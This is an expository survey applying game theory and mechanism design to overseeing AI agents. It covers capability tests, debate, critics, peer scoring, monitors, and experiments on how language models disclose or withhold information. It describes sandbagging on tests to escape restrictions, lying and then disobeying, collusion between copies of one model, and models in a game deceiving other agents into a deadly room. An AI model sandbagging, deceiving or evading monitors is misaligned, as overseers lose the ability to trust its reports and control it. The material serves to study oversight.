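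A "report" in this model can be any behavior that the overseer uses to decide how to treat the agent later, such as a score on a capability test, a request for permission, answers in an interview or conduct during a trial period. An agent misreports if it deliberately fails the test or behaves better during the trial than it will afterwards.

An agent can hide abilities it has but cannot fake ones it lacks. It can pass for another agent if it can take every action the other can and has information at least as useful for every decision. This ordering meets Green and Laffont's condition, and Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for it. Any rule can be replaced by one under which the agent reports its type and receives a recommendation to do what an agent of that type would have done under the original rule. A false report gains the agent nothing new, because any agent that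 can pass for another could already have sent the other's messages under the original rule.

Because the agent acts after it reports, the mechanism must make being both honest and obedient the agent's best strategy. A rule that deters honest agents from disobeying and obedient agents from lying may still not deter an agent from lying and then disobeying. For example, an agent might deliberately fail a test of hacking skill, receive internet access because it seems harmless, and then use the access to hack.

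The principle narrows the search for a good rule, but it doesn't ensure that agents will tell the truth in practice, because the rule may have other equilibria, besides the honest one, in which agents misreport.

### When an agent gains by failing a test

Several AI companies decide how widely to deploy a model based on its scores on capability tests. Bergemann and colleagues study when such a policy still works if an agent underperforms on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. In their model, an agent's ability is the highest action it can take, and its bias depends on its ability in a way the overseer knows. The overseer sets a cap on actions for each test score, which might represent a limit on spending or tool use.

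Suppose there are two equally common kinds of agent. The less capable kind can take actions up to 0.9 and the more capable kind up to 1. The overseer wants to cap each at 1 minus its bias. In the first case, the less capable agent has a bias of 0.3 and the more capable agent a bias of 0.1, so the best caps are 0.7 and 0.9. The more capable agent passes the test because failing would bring the tighter cap. The less capable agent would also prefer the looser cap but cannot pass. Each agent gets the cap the overseer would have chosen if it had known the agent's kind, and the expected loss is 0.0313.

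Now reverse the biases. The best cap is 0.9 for the less capable agent and 0.7 for the more capable one, so the more capable agent fails the test on purpose. If the overseer takes the scores at face value, both agents get a cap of 0.9 and its loss is 0.0360. It does better to ignore the scores and give both the same cap, which should be 1 minus the root mean square of the biases:

1 − √((0.1² + 0.3²)/2) ≈ 0.776

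The loss is then 0.0332. No set of caps based on the scores gives a lower loss, because the more capable agent takes the low score whenever the high score has a tighter cap.

A low score doesn't prove that an agent lacks an ability, so an overseer can reward a high score but cannot penalize it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that evaluation gives the overseer the same result as full information whenever bias falls as ability rises, and does no better than a single cap for all agents whenever bias rises with ability. If agents of medium ability are the most biased, the best policy sets the same cap for a range of them and a looser cap for agents that prove they are more capable.

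These findings pose a problem for the companies' policies, which generally impose stricter conditions on more capable models. Such policies make sense if capable models are more dangerous, but they also give a model that wants freedom a reason to fail tests on purpose. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. Researchers have tried to bring out hidden abilities, for example by adding a little random noise to a model. A test that an agent could not deliberately fail would restore the value of evaluation even when bias rises with ability.

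The overseer's added loss from being unable to screen agents depends on the parameter values. In the two-agent example, the loss is 0.0313 with screening and 0.0332 with a well-chosen common cap, an increase of about 6 percent. With no caps, it would be 0.0403. In this example, introducing the common cap reduces the loss far more than adding an accurate test would.

In this example, the overseer gains nothing by committing in advance to how it will use the scores. If it chose caps after seeing them, it would give a cap of 0.7 to any agent that revealed high ability and a bias of 0.3. Such agents would therefore fail the test, and the overseer's best cap for the mixed group that failed would again be 0.776. The overseer still has to commit to leaving the agent's action alone once the cap is in place.

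### What it is worth to know the bias

In a second application, Bergemann and colleagues assume that all agents are fully capable and that only their bias is unknown. Any agent can then pass for any other, so reports are useless and a single cap is best, provided no possible bias is too large. They use this case to compare training methods that differ in the average bias they produce and in how much that bias varies, and they call low variation "interpretability".

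A method that always produces a bias of 0.2 leaves the overseer with a loss of 0.0293. A method that produces 0.1 or 0.3 with equal probability has the same average bias but a loss of 0.0332, so the predictable method is better for the overseer. At an average of 0.4, the unpredictable method is better. A bias that is always 0.4 gives a loss of 0.0747, while an even chance of 0.3 or 0.5 gives 0.0726, because the cap limits the harm from the more biased agent and the overseer benefits from the less biased one.

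Learning about a given agent never hurts an overseer that sets the cap afterwards. If the overseer could find out whether a particular agent has a bias of 0.3 or 0.5, it could set the cap to suit, and its expected loss would fall from 0.0726 to 0.0687. The comparison between the two training methods therefore does not show that studying a badly biased agent can hurt.

In the model, the two goals are connected because reducing variation is worth more when the average bias is low. The overseer gives a well-aligned agent more freedom, so a surprise can do more harm.

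### Permissions that change over time

All of this happens in a single round. Bergemann and colleagues note that real agents act over long periods, that an overseer may revise its rules after seeing what the agents do, and that an agent may not know whether it is being tested.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends the framework to many periods. An agent's aims and abilities may change, and what it reports or does today affects what it is allowed to do tomorrow. The overseer can therefore penalize the agent by restricting its future permissions, which is not possible in a single task. An agent that values access to tools next month has a reason to behave well this month, even if the overseer cannot fine it. This works only if the agent persists from one period to the next and future access affects its choices.

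Tian separates three obstacles to good control. The agent must gain something from revealing what it privately knows, and it may have to gain more when it can hide its abilities but not exaggerate them. The overseer must also make the right action worthwhile for the agent when it cannot see what the agent does. In one example, the restrictions caused by what the agent privately knows at the start shrink by a constant proportion each period, which supports granting autonomy in stages. Restrictions caused by hidden actions need not shrink, so it may be best to loosen permissions and later tighten them again.

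More monitoring gives the overseer more options in this model, but the overseer should not necessarily reveal everything it finds, because an agent that learns exactly what the monitor has seen may also learn when it can safely misbehave.

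## Several informed agents

An overseer who cannot judge an agent's work can ask a second agent to criticize it. In the earlier example, a coding agent's work is equally likely to have quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Suppose the coding agent and a reviewing agent both know the quality and can prove it without effort. The coding agent gains when approval rises, and the reviewing agent gains when it falls.

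Suppose that the overseer infers nothing from silence and gives 3, the average, if neither agent proves anything. The author then proves a 4 or a 5, the reviewer proves a 1 or a 2, and a 3 gets the right approval without proof. The overseer's expected loss is zero, compared with 1 if it had heard only from the author. The loss would still be zero with a worse default, because if the overseer gave 4 for silence, the reviewer would also prove a 3.

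Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between sufficiently opposed parties can reduce or eliminate the decision-maker's need for sophistication and prior knowledge. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, it is enough that in every state of the world some sender wants that state known.

The reviewer has to be informed. If it knows the quality of the work only 80 percent of the time, bad work goes undetected in the other 20 percent of cases, and the expected loss is 0.2.

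The reviewer also has to want lower approval than the author does. If both agents gain from higher approval, neither reveals a 1 or a 2, and the loss returns to 1. Because the reviewer loses nothing by presenting proof, only the direction of its interest matters. It still exposes bad work if it values the author's approval half as much as its own reward for lowering that approval, but it never does if it values the approval more than the reward.

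Finally, the reviewer must be able to prove its claims. If it cannot, this overseer again gives a 3 to work worth 1 or 2. A skeptical overseer would still recognize the bad work from the author's silence.

### How little proof is enough

A rival can help even when the author cannot prove that its work is good. In an earlier example, half of all agents hid a serious bug, the rest could not prove that their work was sound, and the overseer gave everyone 0.5. If a rival reviewer knows of any such bug and can produce a failing test, the overseer can give 0.8, the value of sound work, whenever the reviewer produces no such test. The overseer's expected loss then falls from 0.09 to zero.

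It may even be enough for the reviewer to show that a false claim is false, without showing what the true quality is. Suppose the overseer asks the author to rate its work from 1 to 5 and accepts that rating unless the reviewer refutes it, in which case the overseer gives the work a 1. If an author with work of quality 2 claimed a 4, the reviewer would refute the claim and the work would get a 1, so the author claims a 2.

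In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) looked for rules that lead to correct conclusions even when the decision-maker knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. In their model, the speakers take turns and can prove only some claims. They found that the speakers need to be able to prove surprisingly little if the decision-maker knows that their preferences conflict.

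Rivalry also affects which tests agents choose. An agent without a rival may pick a test that flawed code sometimes passes. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020), senders with exactly opposed interests each design a test whose result the receiver sees. If the code is either sound or flawed, and the senders care about what the receiver learns, the receiver finds out which it is in every equilibrium. Any remaining doubt would favor one side, and the other could do better with a more revealing test. The result fails when the senders have very few tests to choose from, and adding a rival can then reduce what the receiver learns.

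### When a rival keeps an agent quiet

If disclosure is costly, a second agent can make the first disclose less. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) studied agents that may each have their own evidence or none. When disclosure is free, each agent discloses what it would alone, so the overseer gains from the extra evidence.

Suppose instead that an author has evidence that its code is 80 percent likely to be sound. If it stays silent, the overseer will think the code is 60 percent likely to be sound. Disclosing the evidence is as bad for the author as a 15-point drop in the overseer's confidence. If no other agent is informed, the author discloses, because doing so raises that confidence by 20 points. Now suppose a second agent will, half the time, reveal for certain whether the code is sound. The author expects the overseer's confidence after such a revelation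 to average 80 percent, because it thinks the code is 80 percent likely to be sound. Silence therefore leads to an expected confidence of 70 percent, and the author stays silent because disclosing would add only 10 points, less than the 15 it would lose.

This effect can be strong enough that the overseer does worse with two agents than with one, even if the two want opposite things. It reverses when agents are penalized for hiding evidence, for instance because an audit may expose the omission. Each agent then discloses more because of the other, and Kartik and colleagues show that a second agent always helps the overseer. An overseer who adds a reviewer therefore has a reason to also add penalties for concealment.

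### Two agents without proof

An overseer can compare agents' reports instead of requiring proof. Suppose two agents know q exactly, and both want as much approval as possible. They report at the same time, and the overseer believes them if they agree and gives zero approval if they don't. An agent that expects the other to tell the truth loses by lying. Hu and Sobel (2018) note in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* that two senders with identical information are enough for full disclosure by cheap talk. But if each agent's estimate is slightly off, the reports almost never match, and if the agents can coordinate, both will report 1.

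A critic usually sees the author's claim before responding. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) analyzes a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn, and proves that no equilibrium reveals everything they know. Consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction. The working-paper version (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) qualifies the benefit of opposed biases, adding that "a cabinet of extremists is of no value."

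Suppose the author wants approval 0.12 above the true quality and the critic wants it 0.12 below. The overseer accepts a correction only if the critic would not have gained from making it had the author's claim been true. The critic can therefore lower a claim only by 0.24 or more. If quality is 0.5 and the author says so, the smallest cut the critic can make brings approval down to 0.26. The critic wants 0.38, and 0.26 is no closer to that than 0.5, so it leaves the claim alone. If the author claims 0.55 instead, the critic brings approval down to 0.31, and the author ends up with less than the 0.5 it would have got by being honest.

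The rule fails to prevent exaggeration near the bottom of the scale. An author with work of quality 0.1 can claim 0.22, because the critic would have to lower the claim to −0.02, which the overseer knows is impossible. On a scale with no limits, such a rule reveals everything, as Miura (2012) explains in *Strategic Communication Games*.

Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two experts can reveal everything about a question with several dimensions, even if their biases are large. The overseer asks each expert only about something it has no reason to lie about. Suppose the agent that wrote the code wants the overseer to overrate the code's speed and security by the same amount. That agent has no reason to lie about the difference between them. If the critic wants speed overrated and security underrated by the same amount, it has no reason to lie about their sum. The overseer can work out both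 qualities from the difference and the sum. The method fails only if the two biases lie along the same line, because both agents can then be trusted only about the same quantity.

But it also relies on each agent being exactly right. Suppose the critic's figure for the sum contains errors, and code that is much faster than it is secure tends to be better overall. The overseer would then use the author's report on the difference to improve its estimate of the sum. Since the author wants the sum overrated, it gains by overstating the difference. If the overseer subtracts a correction, the author adds it back, as a single agent with a fixed bias would.

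Miura describes two further weaknesses. Battaglini's result requires qualities with no upper or lower limit, and it holds only in special cases when the experts speak in turn. Extra dimensions also let opposed experts compromise. For example, two experts who disagree about the total tax on alcohol may both be happy with a wine tax that is too low and a whiskey tax that is too high. An author and a critic might likewise settle on overrating one module and underrating another.

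### Debate before a weaker judge

In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue over an answer and a person or a weaker model judges which one is right. Debate shares the main assumptions of Milgrom and Roberts's model. The debaters know more than the judge, one wins only if the other loses, and the judge can check at least some of what they say. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because a debater may make a persuasive argument that is too hard for the judge to evaluate.

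Experiments suggest that checkable evidence matters a great deal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts that debate beat advice from a single model when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but that short debates without full access to the information did not make judges more accurate. Quotations from the text are hard evidence if the judge can confirm them.

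In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming and logic problems where the judge could see everything. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, by 7 to 16 points over a setup where only the proposer spoke. Most of the gain came from judges endorsing fewer wrong answers. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided nearly all of the benefit.

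In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked much less once a critic had spoken. It summarized the critic's objection as testimony instead of verifying it. Because both problems occurred together, and in only two pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Milgrom and Roberts's model leaves out the judge's failure to check, since even their unsophisticated decision-maker recognizes proof. A judge that treats a counterexample as one more opinion loses the benefit of a rival who can provide it.

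Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict, even from a reliable judge, settles only the question put to the judge and not everything the transcript conveys.

### Copies of one model

Using one model as both author and critic can undermine the assumption that the critic is informed. Suppose the model finds 80 percent of the bugs in its code and fixes them before submitting it. If the critic is a different model that is equally good but overlooks different bugs, it finds 80 percent of the rest, and 4 percent of the original bugs remain. If the critic is a copy that overlooks the same bugs as the author, it finds none of them, and 20 percent remain. Both critics may report that they did their best, and when the copy reports no bugs, the overseer cannot tell that it was unable to find the ones that remain.

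Copies may also share aims. Two debaters with opposed rewards will not expose the flaws in a change if both care more about getting it merged than about winning. Copies may share mistaken beliefs too, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) suggests that the one that has to argue for the truth may then argue less well. The paper's debaters argued about subjective questions, so its finding does not show whether debate favors the truth.

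Asking more copies of an agent does not solve the problem of shared aims. Chen (2025), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, studied senders who share the same aims, have separate and imperfect information, and vote on a proposal. The receiver sees the tally and then decides. Suppose a hundred reviewing agents want to merge only excellent changes, while the overseer would also accept middling ones. A reviewer's vote matters only when the tally is at the overseer's threshold. If the other votes are informative, the reviewer can infer that in this case the change is probably middling or bad, so it votes against the change regardless of its own findings.

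Chen proved that as the number of senders grows, each vote conveys almost no information, and the receiver never fully learns the truth. This can happen even if middling proposals are very rare. The overseer can fix this by committing to choose at random between two suitable majority rules.

### Peer reports and coupled rewards

Bergemann and colleagues extend their model to several agents. In one of their examples, each agent's report is scored against another's. In a version about code, two reviewers check code that is sound half the time. If the code is sound, both get a clean result. If it is flawed, one of them, chosen at random, gets a warning. The overseer wants both to approve sound code and both to reject flawed code, but each reviewer prefers to approve. The overseer scores their reports as follows.

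| Reports | Scores |
|---|---|
| Both "clean" | 7/9 each |
| One "clean", one "warning" | 1/9 for "clean", 1 for "warning" |
| Both "warning" | −1 each |

A reviewer with a clean result thinks there is a 2/3 probability that the other reviewer also has one. If the other is honest, the reviewer expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. A reviewer with a warning knows that the other has a clean result, and gets 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. In both cases, telling the truth earns 2/9 more. The overseer also cancels each reviewer's preference for approving and sets an unlimited penalty for disobeying the overseer's decision.

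Under their assumptions, a scheme of this kind can implement any feasible rule. The overseer must know what each type of agent believes about the others, those beliefs must differ between types, and rewards must be free and unlimited. The agents must also choose their reports separately, because two copies that chose together would always say "clean". Each would then average 7/9 instead of 2/3, and the overseer would approve everything. Bergemann and colleagues nevertheless cite experiments by Qiu and others (2026) in which training on peer scores restored most of the accuracy that models had lost to deceptive fine-tuning.

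In the second example, two agents each take an action that should match the state, and each agent's reward depends on the gap between the two actions. The overseer doesn't know either agent's bias but knows how one determines the other. The more one agent leans upward, the more the other leans downward. If the biases are exact opposites, the formula reduces to an equal fine on both agents, proportional to the square of the gap.

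For example, let the biases be 0.12 and −0.12 and the fine 4.5 times the squared gap. The agents then act 0.012 above and below the truth, and the overseer's combined loss falls from 0.0288 to 0.0003. The fine brings their actions together, and they meet near the truth because their biases are equal and opposite. Two copies that both have a bias of 0.12 would both act 0.12 above the truth and incur no fine. It is an open problem how best to set rewards when the overseer does not know how the biases are related.

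### A weak monitor and a stronger agent

A monitor may be useful even if it cannot judge the work. In a third example from Bergemann and colleagues, a weak monitor can see the strong agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but does not know which action is right. The monitor also has a known bias of its own. The overseer can let the monitor approve or reject the strong agent, limit the agent's actions, or set the agent's rewards. If the monitor rejects the agent, the action is fixed at 1/2.

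The table applies their formulas to a monitor with a bias of 0.1 and gives the overseer's expected loss.

| Strong agent's bias | Monitor approves or rejects | Monitor sets limits | Monitor sets rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.063 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards can make the strong agent do exactly what the monitor wants, so the overseer's loss depends only on the monitor's bias. The overseer should let the monitor set rewards if the strong agent's bias is 0.3 in more than about 12 percent of cases. If the share is below about 9 percent, the overseer should let the monitor only approve or reject, and between 9 and 12 percent it should let the monitor set limits.

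The overseer can do better by offering the monitor a menu of reward schedules. Each schedule cancels one possible bias but makes extreme actions tempting, such as 1.8 when the right action lies between 0 and 1. The strong agent takes an extreme action only if the monitor chose the schedule for the wrong bias. If the monitor understates the strong agent's bias by 0.1 to get the actions it prefers, the agent chooses 1.8 in a tenth of cases, and the monitor's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.056. The monitor therefore reports the bias truthfully, and the overseer gets the right action every time. The overseer needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias.

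This result requires the monitor to see the strong agent's bias exactly. If an honest monitor underestimates the bias by 0.1, the overseer's expected loss is 0.081, almost as large as the 0.083 from ignoring both agents.

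## How people and language models play these games

These results all assume that both sides reason well about each other. Economists have tested that assumption since the 1980s by paying people to play sender and receiver, and researchers now put language models in the same roles. Both people and models depart from equilibrium, sometimes to the receiver's benefit.

### People who face silence

Jin, Luca and Martin tested a game almost identical to the earlier example with qualities of 1 to 5 in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015; journal version 2021). At Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played 45 rounds each, with new random pairs every round. A computer drew a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Receivers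 earned more for more accurate guesses, and senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the number was. In equilibrium, senders report every number from 2 to 5, and receivers guess 1 when they hear nothing.

Some participants kept the same role throughout, while others switched roles at random. After each round, some of those who switched also learned the true number, the guess and their own payoff.

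| | Equilibrium | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 5 | 100% | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 100% | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 100% | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 1 | any share | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Average unreported number | 1 | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
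| Average guess after silence | 1 | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed about half a point too high when a sender stayed silent. In the group with fixed roles, senders who reported a 2 got an average guess of 2.20, and those who stayed silent got 2.24. This overestimate left senders with no reason to report a 2, so unraveling stopped there.

After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked the participants what they thought the other side had done. Senders without feedback estimated that receivers' average guess after silence was 2.27 with fixed roles and 2.14 with changing roles, close to the true figures. Receivers, however, thought that senders had reported only about 27 percent of the 2s, when the true figure was above 40 percent, and they also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. They therefore believed that silence concealed higher numbers than it did. Many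 participants played both roles, so the same people could judge receivers accurately when sending and still misjudge senders when receiving. One explanation is that a receiver has to imagine what a sender would have done with each possible number, and people find this kind of hypothetical reasoning hard.

The researchers estimated that most receivers either came close to drawing the correct inference from silence or drew almost none. An agent that faces an unfamiliar overseer therefore doesn't know whether the overseer will respond to its silence with a low estimate or an average one.

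Raising the pay tenfold in an extra round did not help receivers, who still lost about a tenth of what the best guess would have earned. In a version with ten numbers, receivers also guessed too high after silence, averaging 3.4 when the average unreported number was 2.6.

Feedback made receivers' guesses more accurate. Over the last 15 rounds, receivers with feedback guessed 1.50 on average when the unreported numbers averaged 1.46, while receivers with fixed roles and no feedback guessed 2.18 when the average was 1.59. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed some participants how often senders had reported each number, but guesses over the next five rounds didn't improve. An overseer who wants to learn what an agent's silence means should therefore check its own estimates against some of the undisclosed work, instead of relying on a summary of how often agents disclose.

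If an overseer faced the senders with fixed roles and always guessed 2.24 after silence, its expected loss, measured by squared error as before, would be 0.39, compared with 2 if nobody disclosed. Better guessing alone could cut the loss only to 0.29, by using the true average of the unreported numbers. More than two fifths of that remaining loss comes from the few senders who failed to report a 4 or a 5, presumably by mistake. Most of the rest would disappear only if senders expected lower guesses and disclosed more.

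### Markets, films and salad dressing

Unraveling has occurred in laboratory markets. In *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) let sellers either reveal an item's quality or ask buyers to bid on it blind. Behavior closely fit a model in which buyers assume the worst about unrevealed items, but only after a period of gradual unraveling. These buyers competed in auctions, whereas each receiver in the Harvard experiment was paired with one sender. Jin and colleagues caution that auctions introduce their own biases, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results is due to competition.

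What people learn in one setting may not help them in another. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and Schipper (2018) in which participants had trouble applying what they had learned with one set of possible states to a different set. An overseer who has learned to distrust a report that omits load tests may still overlook a missing security review.

Disclosure outside the laboratory is often incomplete, but there are usually several possible explanations. Some of the clearer evidence on how receivers interpret non-disclosure comes from the film industry. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that studios tend to withhold weaker films from critics until release, and that audiences do not fully infer from the missing reviews that these films are worse.

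Many grocery products carried no nutritional information until the law required it. Mathios (2000) studied the effect of that requirement on salad dressings. Jin and colleagues use the fat content of dressing as an example of a quality that buyers can't easily learn from experience. People know from the first bite whether a cereal is crunchy, but they can't tell how much fat is in a dressing by eating it. Code has qualities of both kinds. A broken login page is obvious immediately, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years, so an overseer gets little feedback about what an agent's silence on security meant.

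### Cheap talk between people

Cai and Wang (2006) ran an experiment in which senders could lie to receivers about a secret number. According to a summary by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, senders conveyed less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but still more than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

Receivers err in the same direction. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) describes them as trusting messages too much even when they know the sender's incentives. The two tendencies can sustain each other, because a sender has less reason to exaggerate wildly if the receiver discounts messages only a little.

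One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead, which economists call level-k reasoning. In equilibrium theory, senders exaggerate and receivers correct for it until only a few vague claims remain credible. If both sides stop after a step or two, each report still depends closely on quality, and an overseer who knows where the agent stopped can infer the true quality from the report. A dislike of lying would also make senders more informative, and these experiments alone don't show how much each cause contributes.

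### Language models that add their bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had language models play the sender in the same game. In the prompt, they gave the model the quality q, the size of the bias and the payoffs, and asked for one short message. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B each played at five levels of bias, with three versions of the prompt and 200 values of q, for 12,000 messages in total.

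The researchers divided the range of quality, q, into 20 equal parts to measure how much a message conveyed. Scores run from 0, when the message conveys nothing about q, to 1, when it shows which part q falls in. The table compares the models with the most informative equilibrium. The shift is the average amount the models added when the true quality was zero.

| Bias | Information conveyed: models | Information conveyed: equilibrium | Shift in reports | Overseer's expected loss: models | Overseer's expected loss: equilibrium |
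|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.077 | 0.004 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.130 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

The models reported a number close to the true quality plus their bias, rather than sorting quality into a few intervals. When the bias was largest, they added somewhat less at high quality, probably in part because a report above 1 makes little sense.

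The models added exactly their bias to their reports, as people who think one step ahead would. This is the best reply to an overseer who takes reports literally. It is not an equilibrium, because an agent that expected the overseer to subtract its bias would add twice as much. The models sent one message per game and never saw a reply, so they could not learn that an overseer might correct for the shift.

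At a bias of 0.12, if reports exceed the truth by exactly that amount, an overseer who takes them literally has a loss of 0.0144, less than half the equilibrium loss of 0.035. An overseer who knows the shift can subtract it and eliminate the loss. The models' actual reports were noisier, so a loss of 0.010 remained after correction.

To make the correction, an overseer needs examples whose true quality it knows. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical formula that the researchers fitted to messages with known values of q, separately for each model, bias and prompt. An overseer of a coding agent could build a similar sample by examining some finished work in full. If it only wants to pick the best of several pieces of work by the same agent, it doesn't need to know the shift, because adding the same amount to every report doesn't change their order.

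The results depend on how the receiver reads a message. Nearly all messages contained a number, and reading only that number gives an average score of 0.70 across the four biases, still more than twice the equilibrium average of 0.32. But software that compares texts by their general meaning couldn't tell one number from another, and rated the same messages as nearly uninformative.

The researchers had planned to rely mainly on a count of the intervals the models used. But the count was two even when there was no bias and the models reported quality almost perfectly, so it evidently could not detect full disclosure. The evidence for excess disclosure therefore comes from the information scores and from comparing the reports directly with the truth.

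Telling the models to maximize their payoff had almost the same effect as telling them that honesty was important. In the Confidence Game, by contrast, gpt-oss-120b bluffed on more than half of its hard tasks after a prompt described it as strategic.

Some of the excess disclosure may also reflect misunderstanding. When asked which decision each side would like best, Claude answered correctly in all 15 tests and GPT-4o in 13, but Llama in only one. Llama may have repeated the number in its prompt. Excluding Llama barely changes the overall result, so misunderstanding can't explain all of the excess disclosure.

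### Models that give away a secret

A sender may also reveal too much because it misjudges what others can infer. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play The Chameleon, a party game. Three of four players know a secret word from a list of 16. The fourth, the chameleon, knows only the list. Each player says one word, then all four vote on who the chameleon is. The three win only if they identify the chameleon and it then fails to guess the secret word. Their clues must therefore show that they know the word without giving it away.

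The three players who know the secret word would win 23 percent of games if they gave uninformative clues and always voted for the same player, because they would find the chameleon a quarter of the time and it would then guess the word wrong 15 times in 16. With GPT-5 as the chameleon, no team of models won more than 6 percent. The GPT-5 team identified the chameleon in 64 of 100 games, but the chameleon guessed the word every time. When GPT-4.1 played, the chameleon could guess the word from the first clue alone about 85 percent of the time.

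Instructions to be cryptic made little difference to the players' win rate. With Llama 3.1 on both sides, it rose only from 6 to 7 percent. Identified chameleons guessed the word less often, 68 percent of the time instead of 86, but the players identified the chameleon half as often.

These models revealed the word even though they had a strong incentive to hide it, so their disclosure was not a sign of honesty. Karabag and colleagues suggest that the models underestimate how much others can infer from a clue. An overseer can exploit this weakness while it lasts, for instance by having a capable model read an agent's reports for things the agent didn't mean to reveal. But the overseer should not treat such slips as evidence that the agent wants to be open.

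### Models that keep quiet

Newer models do withhold information in some settings. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) placed four agents, each running on a different model, in a simulated world with four rooms. Three rooms hold food and the fourth is a "death room". An agent scores 2 if it is alone with food, 1 if it shares with one other, and 0 if three or more share. It loses a point if it enters the death room. One agent is told which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information.

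If the informed agent warns the others about the death room and all four spread out across the food rooms, two eat alone and two share, for an average of 1.5 points each. If one of the others enters the death room instead, the remaining three can each score 2. The informed agent can therefore gain half a point on average by letting another agent enter the death room.

The informed agent deceived the others in 73 percent of 392 runs, although the prompt never asked for deception. The rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception is broad and includes staying silent, as Grok usually did. The two Claude models usually went further by proposing the death room to another agent, Opus 5 in 90 percent of its runs and Fable 5 in 82 percent.

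In another version, the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was deadly. Deception then fell sharply in six of the eight models. Disclosure theory predicts a change in this direction, because receivers can be suspicious of silence only if they know that someone is informed. The announcement may also have worked more simply, by prompting the other agents to ask. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behavior of only one model.

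Agents often doubted honest warnings, and those that challenged a warning entered the death room twice as often as those that didn't. Their doubt was understandable, since an agent that wanted a food room to itself might also call that room deadly. But the result shows that distrusting claims is different from distrusting silence. An overseer who distrusts everything an agent says may disregard its true warnings, which are often cheap talk.

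### When some claims can be checked

*Verification Required* introduces MixTalk, a game in which a report mixes claims that the receiver can check with claims that it can't. A sender privately knows 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. The receiver has tools to check half of them but can make only a few checks, each of which lowers its payoff. The sender chooses which attributes to mention and adds a short persuasive statement. Each claim the sender makes lowers its payoff, and it loses all credit for persuasion if a fully reliable check exposes a lie. The receiver then estimates every attribute, including those the sender left out.

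Five models played each other in both roles. The table gives their results in the games with 12 attributes.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver | Accuracy as receiver | Spending on checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | −0.20 | 0.83 | 1.03 |
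| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.33 |

The researchers conclude that good senders tend to be poor receivers. Kimi was the best sender and a weak receiver, and Gemini was the reverse. But GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles, so the pattern holds only among the other four models.

The table also suggests that the good senders were not especially gullible. A receiver's payoff is its accuracy minus its spending on checks. All five had nearly the same accuracy and differed mainly in how much they spent. When the researchers told Grok how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim and capped its checks, its payoff in the 24-attribute games rose by 6.5 percent, mostly because it spent less. An overseer choosing a model to review reports should therefore find out how accurate it is and how well it chooses what to check.

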